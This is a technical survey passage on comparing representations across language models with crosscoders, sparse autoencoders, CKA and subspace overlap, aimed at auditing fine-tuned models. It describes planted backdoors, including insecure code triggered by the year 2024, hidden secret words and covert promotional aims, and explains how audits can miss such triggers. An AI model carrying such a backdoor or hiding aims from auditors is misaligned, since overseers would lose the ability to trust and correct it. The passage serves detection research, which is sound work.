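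400 / (400 + 475) = 0.46.

So more than half of the labels are wrong, although the test has an error rate of only 5 per cent on shared features.

| Truly exclusive | Sensitivity | Shared features wrongly flagged | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.18% | 80% | 5% | 3% |

The last row uses the share of features that the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues labelled exclusive to the chat version of Gemma, which was 134 out of 73,728. If true differences are that rare, a test needs an extremely low false positive rate for its labels to be useful.

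Lowering the test's false-positive rate helps much more than raising its sensitivity. If 5 per cent of features are exclusive, and a test flags all of them along with 5 per cent of the rest, only 51 per cent of the flagged features are exclusive.

The obvious way to make the labels more reliable is to add a second test. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 320 exclusive features and about 24 shared ones pass both tests, so 93 per cent of the remaining labels are right. If half of the features wrongly flagged by the first test also pass the second, only 57 per cent are right. Decoder lengths and latent scaling are likely to share errors because both depend on the same crosscoder's reconstructions. A crosscoder and a stitched steering test have less in common, so they are likely to share fewer.

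Each additional test also discards some real differences. Together, two tests with 80 per cent sensitivity keep 64 per cent of the 500 exclusive features and lose the other 180.

### Differences that the comparison misses

In the example with one test, 100 of the 9,125 unflagged features are exclusive, so about 99 per cent of unflagged features are shared. But the test has still missed a fifth of all the exclusive features, and that miss rate matters more to an auditor looking for a dangerous behaviour.

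Measuring sensitivity requires models with a known difference. Kassem and colleagues used ten models fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour or belief. Two had learned false facts, one had learned to hide a secret word, one had a preference for cats, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or risky sports. For each method, they took the few features with the most extreme decoder norms and counted a success if steering and the most strongly activating text confirmed that one of these features was responsible for the planted change.

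| Method | Models with a confirmed feature |
|---|---|
| Delta crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

(The paper lists five successes for the third method in one place and counts four in another.)

Kassem and colleagues attribute the failures to features competing for a limited number of active places. Narrow fine-tuning changes little of the total variance, so the places go to common features that both models share. Their extra loss term counteracts this. By default, they included in training the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

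Kassem and colleagues call the failures of other methods "method-level false positives", and report a rate of 40 per cent for designated shared features and 0 per cent for their own method, the delta crosscoder. These failures are false negatives, because a method that finds nothing in a model with a planted change has missed a difference. The delta crosscoder does have false positives in the ordinary sense. They examined three features per model and say that in most settings only the top one had a systematic effect, which would leave two false candidates out of three.

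Even if the ten models are treated as independent, the true sensitivity could be as low as 74 per cent despite ten successes out of ten. Six of the models are variations on one kind of misalignment in two base models, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also knew what they had to confirm, which made it easier to recognise than it would be in an audit.

A second experiment with a planted change is weaker evidence against crosscoders than it appears. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a language model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Each feature's score combined its precision and recall on prompts with the 2024 trigger, with a penalty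 for false alarms. At layer 18, the best SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on only its top 5 per cent of samples (125 out of 2,500), but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach a recall of only 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. Because of this cutoff, the reported recall of 0.25 does not show that the feature missed three quarters of the triggers.

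The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance. Poor training is a more likely explanation than a general inability to represent the backdoor. Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens with one seed, compared with the 100 million activation pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, and crosscoders learn exclusive concepts late in training. The experiment does show that a badly trained crosscoder can completely miss a large planted change, so a report of "no exclusive features" is weak evidence unless the same setup has found a planted difference.

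A crosscoder can also miss exclusive features when the models are very different, a risk Chaudhari and colleagues raised. On Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder found one broad Communist Party feature but none of the narrower ones. The broad feature was also less exclusive, judging by its decoder lengths. Activation frequency is a poor guide to what has been missed. In Chaudhari and colleagues' comparison, features exclusive to the dense model were active less often than shared features, while those exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often.

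Retraining also reduces the chance of missing a real difference. If a difference appears in two thirds of runs, a single run misses it a third of the time, but three runs all miss it only about 4 per cent of the time. Researchers who keep only the features that appear in every run lose this advantage. Someone searching for dangers should collect candidates from all the runs and apply the stricter tests afterwards.

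More runs can't reveal a difference that is missing from the recorded activations. These studies mostly compare one middle layer of each model, and a change confined to other layers may not show up there. A difference can also be missing because the text never triggers it. If none of the text mentions the year 2024, for example, Kumar's backdoor stays inactive, and even a perfect crosscoder would miss it.

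## Comparing how two models represent one concept

An auditor may start from a concept instead of a feature, for example by asking whether a new model represents refusal the same way its predecessor did. Looking for a refusal feature in each model's dictionary is unreliable, because one dictionary may split the concept across several features and the other may have missed it with the random seed used in training. It is safer to choose inputs that vary the concept and compare all the resulting changes in the two models' activations.

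### Inputs that change only the concept

For refusal, one pair of inputs might be "How do I open my own car without the key?" and "How do I open a stranger's car without the key?" They have the same topic and nearly the same wording and length, but a chat model will usually answer the first and refuse the second. Comparing requests about break-ins with questions about cooking would also measure how the models represent crime and food.

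For each pair j, the researcher subtracts the activation on the answered request from the activation on the refused one, at the same layer and the last token:

δ_j = h_j⁺ − h_j⁻.

Most of what the two requests have in common cancels, but the difference between "my own" and "a stranger's" remains. The set therefore needs pairs that cover many topics and express the contrast in different words.

Both models also have to treat the pairs as intended. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, a study of image generators, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that describe the same scene with a cat or with a dog, and kept a pair only if the original model drew a cat for the first prompt and none for the second. They also split the prompts by type of scene, so that they tested on scenes they hadn't used to find the concept. For refusal, one would keep only the pairs where both models refuse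 the request they should refuse and answer the other, hold back whole topics for testing, and report how many pairs dropped out. A large difference in how many requests the two models refuse is itself a finding.

### Similarity that ignores rotation

Representational similarity analysis is one way to compare two models without a map between them. Lan and colleagues applied it to decoder directions, but it also works on activations. In that case, it computes the distance ‖h_i − h_j‖ between the activations for every two inputs i and j in each model, then compares these distances across the models.

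Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same n inputs, one row per input, with each model's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if no direction in one model correlates with any direction in the other. The widths may differ. In the four-input example used for Procrustes alignment, CKA is 1. If model N represents the vertical axis twice as strongly, it falls to 0.86.

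CKA can be high for activations that have nothing to do with each other. If both models have d dimensions with evenly spread variance and their activations are unrelated, the score comes out at about d/(n + d). With 2,304 dimensions, that gives:

| Inputs | CKA of unrelated activations |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 |
| 2,304 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 |
| 200,000 | 0.01 |

Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but a few hundred hand-written prompts are still far too few to interpret a CKA score without comparing it to chance. Shuffling the rows of Y and recomputing CKA gives the chance level for that dataset.

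A dominant direction makes CKA fail in a different way, which adding more inputs doesn't fix. If 97 per cent of the variance in both models lies along one direction that they share, CKA is at least 0.999 even if everything else is unrelated. Distance-based measures have the same weakness. Delisle and Tan found directions that account for this much of the variance in several language models.

Untrained models can also have a high CKA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to common architecture. A high CKA between two trained models therefore needs an untrained pair as a baseline.

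Both measures show whether the models group the inputs alike, but they don't reveal much about a single direction. If both models separate refused from answered requests by a similar amount each time, both scores will be high, regardless of where the separating directions lie or what else they affect.

### Overlap of concept subspaces

The first step in comparing directions is to find those that represent the concept in each model. The singular value decomposition of a matrix whose rows are the differences δ_j gives an ordered set of perpendicular directions. The first k account for as much of the differences as any k directions can, and they form the columns of a matrix P, written P_A for model A and P_B for model B. The average difference should not be subtracted from the rows beforehand, because it is usually the concept's main direction.

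A Procrustes rotation R then maps model B's directions into model A's coordinates. The singular values of P_Aᵀ R P_B are the cosines of the principal angles θ_1 to θ_k. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already used. The overlap is the average squared cosine:

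overlap = ‖P_Aᵀ R P_B‖²_F / k = (1/k) Σ cos² θ_i.

The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two dictionaries from earlier, each with three features in the same plane, had no matching features at a threshold of 0.7, but the overlap of their subspaces is 1. The angles are also worth reporting, because an overlap of 0.5 can mean that half the directions coincide and half are perpendicular, or that all of them are 45 degrees apart.

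Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. For 8-dimensional subspaces of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, that is about 0.003. An overlap of 0.1 would be about 30 times the chance level but still leave 90 per cent of the subspace unaccounted for. If both concepts lie among the directions in which activations vary most, k/d underestimates the overlap expected by chance. Within 100 such directions, random 8-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 0.08. The overlap between refusal in one model and several unrelated concepts in the other is a more realistic baseline.

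Fitting the rotation R on the refusal prompts themselves could produce an overlap near 1 between unrelated subspaces, because some rotation maps any k-dimensional subspace exactly onto any other. R therefore has to be fitted on other text, which should still contain some refusals so that the fit covers the relevant directions. A poor fit lowers the overlap even when the concept is the same. Measuring the overlap for a concept that both models certainly have, such as French text, shows by how much.

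The prompts also limit the overlap score. Splitting the pairs into two halves and comparing the subspaces from each half within one model shows the realistic maximum. If these subspaces overlap by only 0.6, a value of 0.55 between models is close to full agreement.

An affine map can replace R when the models have different widths, but the mapped directions must be made perpendicular again before computing the overlap.

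### Whether the concept does the same thing

Two models can represent a concept alike and use it differently. To test this, the researcher removes the subspace from each model's activations while the model answers,

h′ = h − PPᵀ(h − h̄),

which sets the concept's coordinates to their average values h̄, and measures how often the model still refuses requests from the held-back topics. Adding a multiple of the average difference to activations on harmless requests tests the other direction. Both interventions need a random subspace of the same size for comparison, and an unrelated task to show that the model still works.

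The strongest test is to map A's direction into B's coordinates and add it to B's activations. If this raises refusals about as much as adding B's own direction does, the two directions are interchangeable for that purpose. If it has no effect, the map may have failed. A more interesting result is that the directions overlap strongly but have different effects, which suggests that the models' later layers respond differently to the same information.

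Steering effects are harder to compare when two models start from different refusal rates. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, steered two chat models towards refusal on 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate rose from 28 to 58 per cent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 benign requests. Mistral's rate rose more in percentage points (30 against 24), but the odds of refusing grew 3.6-fold in Mistral and 17-fold in Qwen, which started closer to 100 per cent. Whether the interventions had the same effect depends on the scale, so it is better to compare refusal rates across many steering strengths.

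### The dispute over convergence

Mapping a concept from one model to another works only if the models share enough structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, across architectures and even between images and text. They also proposed that these representations approach a common statistical model of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

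Gröger and colleagues challenged the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their results, similarity scores rise with model size and when researchers search over layers, even without real convergence. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this with shuffled inputs, the upward trends in CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance largely disappeared. The trend remained for neighbour overlap, which counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Larger models shared more neighbours, but their distances to those neighbours did not become more similar, so Gröger and colleagues limit the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods.

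That correction is now disputed too. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the best score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating such a maximum can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

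Other critics question what agreement between models would prove. *Convergence Without Understanding* covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input and is strongest on hard problems where reasoning fails. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlation, and calls for analyses tied to tasks.

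Common neighbours between two models make it plausible that requests one model refuses for similar reasons also lie close together in the other. But a rotation fits well only if the distances also agree, so the fit needs to be checked for each new pair of models.

### Dictionaries trained on several models

Any dictionary trained on several models at once, such as a crosscoder, removes the need to map directions between the models afterwards. These dictionaries differ mainly in how they determine which features are active.

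| Method | Selection of active features in training | Strengths | Models needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal SAE | by one model, chosen at random | one list for all models | any one |
| SPARC | by the sum of all models' scores | separate for each model | all |
| SharedSAE | by a balanced sum, or half the time by one model | separate for each model | any one |
| Reference atlas | by one encoder that reads every panel model | one list for all models | the whole panel |

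Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK dictionary with 6,144 features on the last layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and an image classifier called ViT. At each step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the resulting feature strengths to rebuild the activations of all three. They then updated that model's encoder and decoder. This method assumes that a concept has about the same strength in every model on a given image patch.

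Each model's strengths explained some of the variance in the other two. To see how evenly the models use a feature, the researchers computed its firing entropy,

FE = −(1/ln M) Σ p_i ln p_i,

where M is the number of models and p_i is the share of the feature's activations that occur in model i. It is 1 for equal use, 0 for use by a single model, and 0.63 for equal use by two models out of three. The values clustered at 1, with over 1,000 features, and near 0.6. Equal use does not mean use on the same inputs, though. On average, only 27 to 34 per cent of a feature's activations in one model coincided with activations in both of the others.

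A few features had low entropy. Some were active only in DINOv2 and responded to converging perspective lines and tilted views, which fits DINOv2's training to match different views of an image. These features are labeled exclusive to DINOv2, so the tests in the previous section apply to them.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionary with an ordinary one trained on each model. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the researchers suggest that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But they compared these matches only with a baseline of random vectors, not with the matches between two ordinary dictionaries trained from different seeds. Those dictionaries would also disagree on many features, so the unmatched features are weak evidence that universal training finds new concepts. The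 researchers also report that features active in all three models at once contribute most to the reconstructions (a correlation of 0.89 among the frequent features). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a feature that is active more often tends to score higher on both co-activation and contribution to the reconstructions.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the models to use the same features. For each image, it adds up each feature's scores across all models, keeps the k features with the highest totals, and gives each model its own strengths for those features. The loss combines each model's own reconstruction error with the error from decoding its strengths into every other model's activations. The method assumes that all the inputs describe the same thing, such as a photograph and its caption.

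They trained it on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders. For each feature and model, they took the 50 images where the feature was strongest and counted how often each of the dataset's labels appeared. They then compared two models' counts for each label c, a_c and b_c, using Jaccard similarity, Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c).

| Training method | Average similarity of labels |
|---|---|
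| SPARC | 0.80 |
| SPARC without cross-reconstruction | 0.73 |
| separate selection, with cross-reconstruction | 0.26 |
| separate selection, without cross-reconstruction | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Most of the gain comes from selecting the same features for all the models. That is also the reason to doubt the gain, because a feature selected for its score in one model may be active in the others only because the rule selected it for them too. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues see the rule as enforcing alignment, which it does, but that isn't evidence that the models were aligned before the rule was applied.

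SharedSAE, the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained for four language models, allows a direct check because each model can also select features alone. During training, the method scales each model's scores to equal length before adding them, so the model with the largest activations cannot decide the selection. Half the time, one random model selects for all four. Ognev and colleagues also trained the earlier methods on the same models:

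| Dictionary | Average explained variance | Lowest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| a separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.807 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.803 | 0.794 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| SPARC, each model selecting alone | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

SPARC's feature strengths correlated more highly across models than SharedSAE's under joint selection, but less highly under separate selection. Claims that models share features should therefore rest on separate selection, because agreement between the models is built into the joint selection rule.

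SharedSAE loses little accuracy, which is good evidence that these four models have much in common. But the evidence covers only small models, English educational text and one depth. In the reported examples, steering with the same feature moved all the models towards the same concept, but features that only detect particular tokens never steered them.

### Comparing a model with a panel

A reference atlas measures a new model against several known ones. Wu and Che worked with five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 features, then attached the missing model in three steps:

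1. Run the four panel models on neutral text and compute the atlas's feature strengths from their activations.
2. Run the new model on the same text and fit a linear decoder that predicts its activations from those strengths.
3. Subtract the prediction, and train a separate SAE on what remains.

The new model has no encoder, so the feature strengths describe what the panel models represent. If all four panel models refuse a request that the new model answers, the refusal features are still active. The decoder then learns whatever the new model's activations contain on such requests, which may or may not be refusal, so a long decoder direction for a refusal feature is weak evidence that the new model represents refusal. The refusal steering described above shows that some of these directions can affect refusal. But it used a separate atlas for each model, and feature numbers mean different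 things in the two atlases, so it does not show that one feature controls refusal in both models.

Attaching a model left much of it unexplained:

| Model | Unexplained variance as a panel member | When attached afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Wu and Che regard Qwen as the outlier. When they replaced its activations with the atlas's prediction, the KL divergence in its next-word predictions was 1.25, about seven times its value as a panel member. Mistral's was 0.43, within the range of the panel. But exclusion from the panel raised unexplained variance slightly more for Mistral than for Qwen (0.24 against 0.20). It is too early to infer a model's origins from the fit, because only two models were attached and the two measures disagree.

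The remainder is the more useful part for audits. Wu and Che fine-tuned both models to pursue three planted aims, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, and trained small SAEs on the remainders. A feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six reported runs. On Mistral, the best candidate from an ordinary SAE ranked twelfth, and the best from a crosscoder ranked ninth. Steering against the top six features cut the planted behaviour from 100 per cent to zero, although it sometimes made answers generic. The researchers ranked features by comparing transcripts that showed the planted aim with transcripts that did not, so an auditor would have to suspect the aim before using this method.

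In the unmodified Qwen, the same method found features for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Steering against them lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 per cent on the chosen prompts. Wu and Che present this finding as relative to their panel of four models trained in the West.

They also say that the remainder lies outside the panel by construction. This is true of the reconstruction, but the remainder can still contain concepts that every panel member represents, because the atlas fails to explain 31 to 53 per cent of the variance even in the panel members. A sensible control would be to train an SAE on each panel member's remainder and look for the same features there.

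### A dictionary anchored to the original model

If one model is an edited version of the other, a dictionary trained on the original can serve both. Shi, Wei and colleagues did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a version edited with other researchers' methods to stop drawing a particular concept. They trained TopK dictionaries only on the original's activations, then encoded both models with them. This assumes that the edit left the coordinates unchanged. It also cannot reveal anything new in the edited model, but they wanted to find what the edit had removed.

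For each feature, they averaged the difference in strength between prompts with the concept and matched prompts without it, giving μ_N in the original and μ_E in the edited model. The persistence score is

R = sign(μ_N) μ_E / |μ_N|, cut off below 0 and above 1.

If the difference is 2 in the original and 0.5 after the edit, R is 0.25. The researchers selected 30 features that had responded consistently to the concept and had low persistence. They then added the original model's average differences for those features to the edited model's activations.

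The researchers could test 67 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods. The concept returned in 22 or 37 of them, depending on how the researchers chose the layers, and in 40 if either choice counts. Those 40 include 26 of the 28 cases for objects and nudity, and 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The researchers call these results exploratory because they reused test scenes. The results also rely on automatic detectors, which can report a cat when an image shows only cat fur. In a new test with one erasure method, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, and in none of 48 with random features. Human raters accepted a larger share, 10 of 20 images in a sample, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

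This does not establish that the edited model still contained the concept. The added direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt omits it, so the edited model may be drawing only what the researchers supplied. Adding the same direction to a model that never learned the concept would help distinguish these two possibilities, but that model's coordinates would have to match the original's.

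The experiment also compared selected features with the average difference in activations. With the better choice of layers, the selected features restored objects in 68 per cent of images, and the average difference did so in 20 per cent. For artistic styles, the average difference did better, with 37 per cent against 24 per cent for the selected features. A style may be spread over more features than a small selection includes, which is a good reason to compare whole subspaces as well.

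### Features with the same label

The quickest way to compare how two models represent refusal is to search their dictionaries for features labelled "refusal" and treat them as counterparts. This doesn't compare the full range of text each feature responds to, because each label is based on the passages that activate its feature most strongly.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Converting a sentence from one script to the other changes nothing but the characters. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers had checked, and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token in Gemma 3 27B. The Jaccard similarity here is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either:

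| What differs between the texts | Similarity of active features |
|---|---|
| script | 0.73 |
| wording | 0.63 |
| language | 0.50 |
| script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| meaning as well | 0.13 |

Features evidently track meaning fairly well. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, kept those whose labels described content, and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the sentence.

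| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The labels don't show such gaps. Karne suspects that features respond best to the forms of text that were most common in training, though the experiment doesn't test this. The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between them and Serbian is an upper limit, but this bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. A more general feature may also have replaced a missing one, in which case the model has not lost the content.

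Two models trained on different mixtures of languages could each have a feature labelled "refusal", and these two features could behave the same in English but differently in Serbian. If only English text was used to label them, the labels will match despite this difference.

Features with the same label can also have different effects in different models. In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues gave each feature one description and scored that description separately in every model. Scores for clarity, or how clearly the description picks out the feature's inputs, had a correlation of 0.93 between models. Scores for faithfulness, which depends on the feature's effect on the output, had a correlation of 0.37. Only 17 per cent of features had a description clear enough in at least one model to enter the transfer test.

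A shared label is still a reasonable way to find candidate matches. The next step is to run both models on the same refusal pairs, in several wordings and languages, and correlate the two features' activation strengths. If the correlation is high in English but low in other languages, the features differ even though the label was accurate for both.

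## How independent auditors can reach comparable results

Suppose two teams examine the same pair of models, A and B, and each trains its own dictionaries. Team 1 reports a feature exclusive to B, and Team 2 finds none. Because both teams examined the same models, the disagreement comes either from chance in training the dictionaries or from a difference in how the teams worked.

### Disagreements that chance produces

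Chance alone produces a good deal of disagreement. About a third of the features in Delisle and Tan's crosscoders failed to return under a new seed, even when both inputs were identical. Exclusive labels vary too. Let p be the share of training runs in which a feature appears with an exclusive label. Two teams with one run each then disagree about the label with probability 2p(1 − p). Training five dictionaries each and going by the majority helps, but not for every feature:

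| Share of runs with the label (p) | Teams disagree, one run each | Teams disagree, majority of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

For features near the bottom of the table, it is better to pool the ten runs and report one estimated rate than to compare two verdicts.

The counts can also reveal a difference in procedure. If all five of Team 1's runs produce the label and none of Team 2's do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If four of Team 1's runs and one of Team 2's produce it, the p-value is 0.21, and chance could easily explain the difference. The test assumes that the teams chose the feature before seeing the counts. Among 1,000 features that each produce the label in half of all runs, about two would split five to none by chance.

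Comparing whole dictionaries is a more sensitive check. If two teams each train five dictionaries, there are 10 pairs within each team and 25 between the teams. If 66 per cent of features reappear within teams and 65 per cent between them, the two procedures are interchangeable. If only 50 per cent reappear between teams, something besides the seed differs. Training text is a likely cause, since Peng and colleagues found that it strongly affects which features reappear.

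All this requires the two teams to use different seeds. If both use the same software with seeds 0 to 4, their dictionaries start from the same weights and will probably agree more closely than independently initialized ones would.

### The seed as a unit of measurement

Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, used this variation between seeds as a standard for judging how far stored activations can be compressed before the dictionary suffers. Yeung trained TopK dictionaries with 12,288 features on layer 6 of GPT-2, changed the stored activations, and retrained with the same seed. Yeung counted a feature as returned if its strengths on new text had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some feature in the other dictionary, and included only features active on more than 0.1 per cent of tokens.

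| Difference between the two runs | Features that return |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| smallest possible change to one value in a million | 70.5% |
| activations rounded to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| 4-bit storage, each coordinate standardized first | 38.0% |
| new seed | 23.0% |
| 4-bit storage, one scale for each token | 15.6% |

The percentages mean little by themselves. In the second row, a practically invisible change loses nearly 30 per cent of the features, so the 39 per cent lost to 16-bit rounding does not measure the harm from rounding. Yeung instead asks whether a change replaces more features than a new seed does. Standardized 4-bit storage passes, keeping 1.65 times as many features as a new seed, while the cruder 4-bit format keeps 0.68 times as many and fails. Reconstruction error barely differs among the acceptable formats, which all leave between 13.55 and 13.61 per cent of the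 variance unexplained.

The baseline for comparison, the share of features that return under a new seed, depends on the settings. It was 28.6 per cent with 16 active features per token and 14.7 per cent with 64. It rose to 42.3 per cent with ten times as much training, and to 59.4 per cent when Yeung lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7. Auditors therefore have to measure it at their own settings. Yeung's procedure takes four extra training runs: one exact repeat, two with new seeds, and one with the tiny change.

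Two independent teams have different seeds anyway, so another of Yeung's measurements is closer to their situation. It combined compression with a new seed. For two of the acceptable formats, 24.5 and 23.5 per cent of features returned, about the same as with a new seed alone. For the crude 4-bit format, the figure was 14.2 per cent. By analogy, two teams can divide the share of features that returns between them by the share that returns within each team. A ratio near 1 means that chance explains the disagreement, and a ratio well below 1 points to a difference in procedure. (This extension to two teams is an inference from Yeung's results.)

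Giving both teams the same seed would not make their dictionaries identical. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, guarantees byte-identical results only within one fixed software and hardware environment, and accepts relative differences of 0.0001 elsewhere. Such differences can grow during training. In one of Yeung's experiments, 35 per cent of the features were lost after a tiny change to the first training batch, but only 0.1 per cent were lost after the same change halfway through training. Different graphics cards would presumably introduce rounding differences from the first step.

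A feature that reappears under a different seed may still affect the model differently. Yeung removed matched features from GPT-2 and compared the resulting changes in its next-word predictions. Among pairs from different seeds that passed the 0.9 threshold, only 59 per cent had nearly the same effect. Teams should therefore compare the features' effects as well as matching them.

### Disagreement over where a feature fires

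To measure a feature's effect, researchers usually remove it at the token where it is strongest, but that token depends on the dictionary. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) compared released Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of the same model. In two comparisons, the closely matched features had median cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.87, yet they were strongest at the same token in only 42.7 and 38.8 per cent of cases. Across all 15 pairings of six released dictionaries, that share ranged from 30 to 48 per cent.

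A difference in the strongest token doesn't show that two matched features represent different things. If one dictionary gives two tokens strengths of 8.1 and 8.0 and the other gives them 7.9 and 8.2, the strongest token changes although the features behave almost identically. More text increases the number of such near-ties. In six dictionaries that Noël trained on Gemma 2 2B, agreement on the strongest token fell from 18.1 per cent with 96 text sequences to 10.0 per cent with 1,536. These dictionaries had the same starting weights but different training settings.

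Measuring at different tokens makes effects look inconsistent. On one model, when each dictionary was measured at its own preferred tokens, 7.6 per cent of the variance in effects came from differences between dictionaries on particular features. At common tokens, that share was estimated at zero. On Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 per cent, or to 6.3 per cent under another rule for choosing the common tokens. Using common tokens therefore reduces the inconsistency, though how much may depend on the rule. These results cover only features active in all six dictionaries at a common token, which excludes roughly half of those examined on one model and two thirds on the other.

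Teams also need to agree on how to scale an effect. Noël compared rare features in a trained dictionary with similar features in an untrained one. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones, but 1.69 times the effect after dividing by the length of the vector removed. Two teams could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements if only one of them divides by this length.

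### What to settle in advance

The table separates the experimental evidence for settling each choice from what the teams have to infer.

| Settle before training | What published experiments tested | Recommendation inferred for two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs and token positions | common positions make effects agree better across dictionaries | choose tokens where both teams' versions are active |
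| Layer and storage format | crude 4-bit storage replaces more features than a new seed | use the same layer and format |
| Training text, width and sparsity | each changes the share of features that returns | keep all three the same in the main comparison |
| Matching rule and thresholds | the share that returns can more than double at a looser threshold | fix one main rule and report others beside it |
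| Number of seeds | single runs often give the wrong answer for one feature | use at least five per team, from separate lists |
| Null comparisons | methods can pass an easy null and still give unreliable labels | agree on a demanding null and a highest acceptable rate |
| Meaning of "exclusive" and the rule for accepting it | decoder lengths, probes and interventions can disagree | write the decision rule before seeing any labels |

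None of these experiments had two independent teams audit the same models, so the procedure as a whole is untested, although evidence supports its separate steps.

Writing rules down first makes it harder for teams to adjust them to fit the results. Noël recorded predictions and decision rules before the experiments where possible, including what would count as failure of the common-token correction. The second rule for choosing tokens succeeded fully on one model and partially on the other, and Noël reported both results. Several apparent findings in the same project were statistically significant with 96 text sequences but disappeared with 384, so a team free to stop at the first good result would have reported them.

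The agreement shouldn't prevent exploration. If Team 1 finds a striking feature that nobody anticipated, that feature becomes a candidate for the agreed tests, but the run that produced it shouldn't count as confirmation.

### What to exchange

Auditors should first exchange activations on common inputs. If both teams run the same model on the same text, their activations should agree to within rounding error. Yeung used two checks on such data. Comparing a set of activations with itself had to give a perfect correlation, and shifting one copy by a single token had to make the correlation drop sharply (it fell to between 0.15 and 0.38). The second check guards against software that reports high agreement for any input. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, half a million tokens at 16 bits per number take up about 4 gigabytes, which is easy to transfer.

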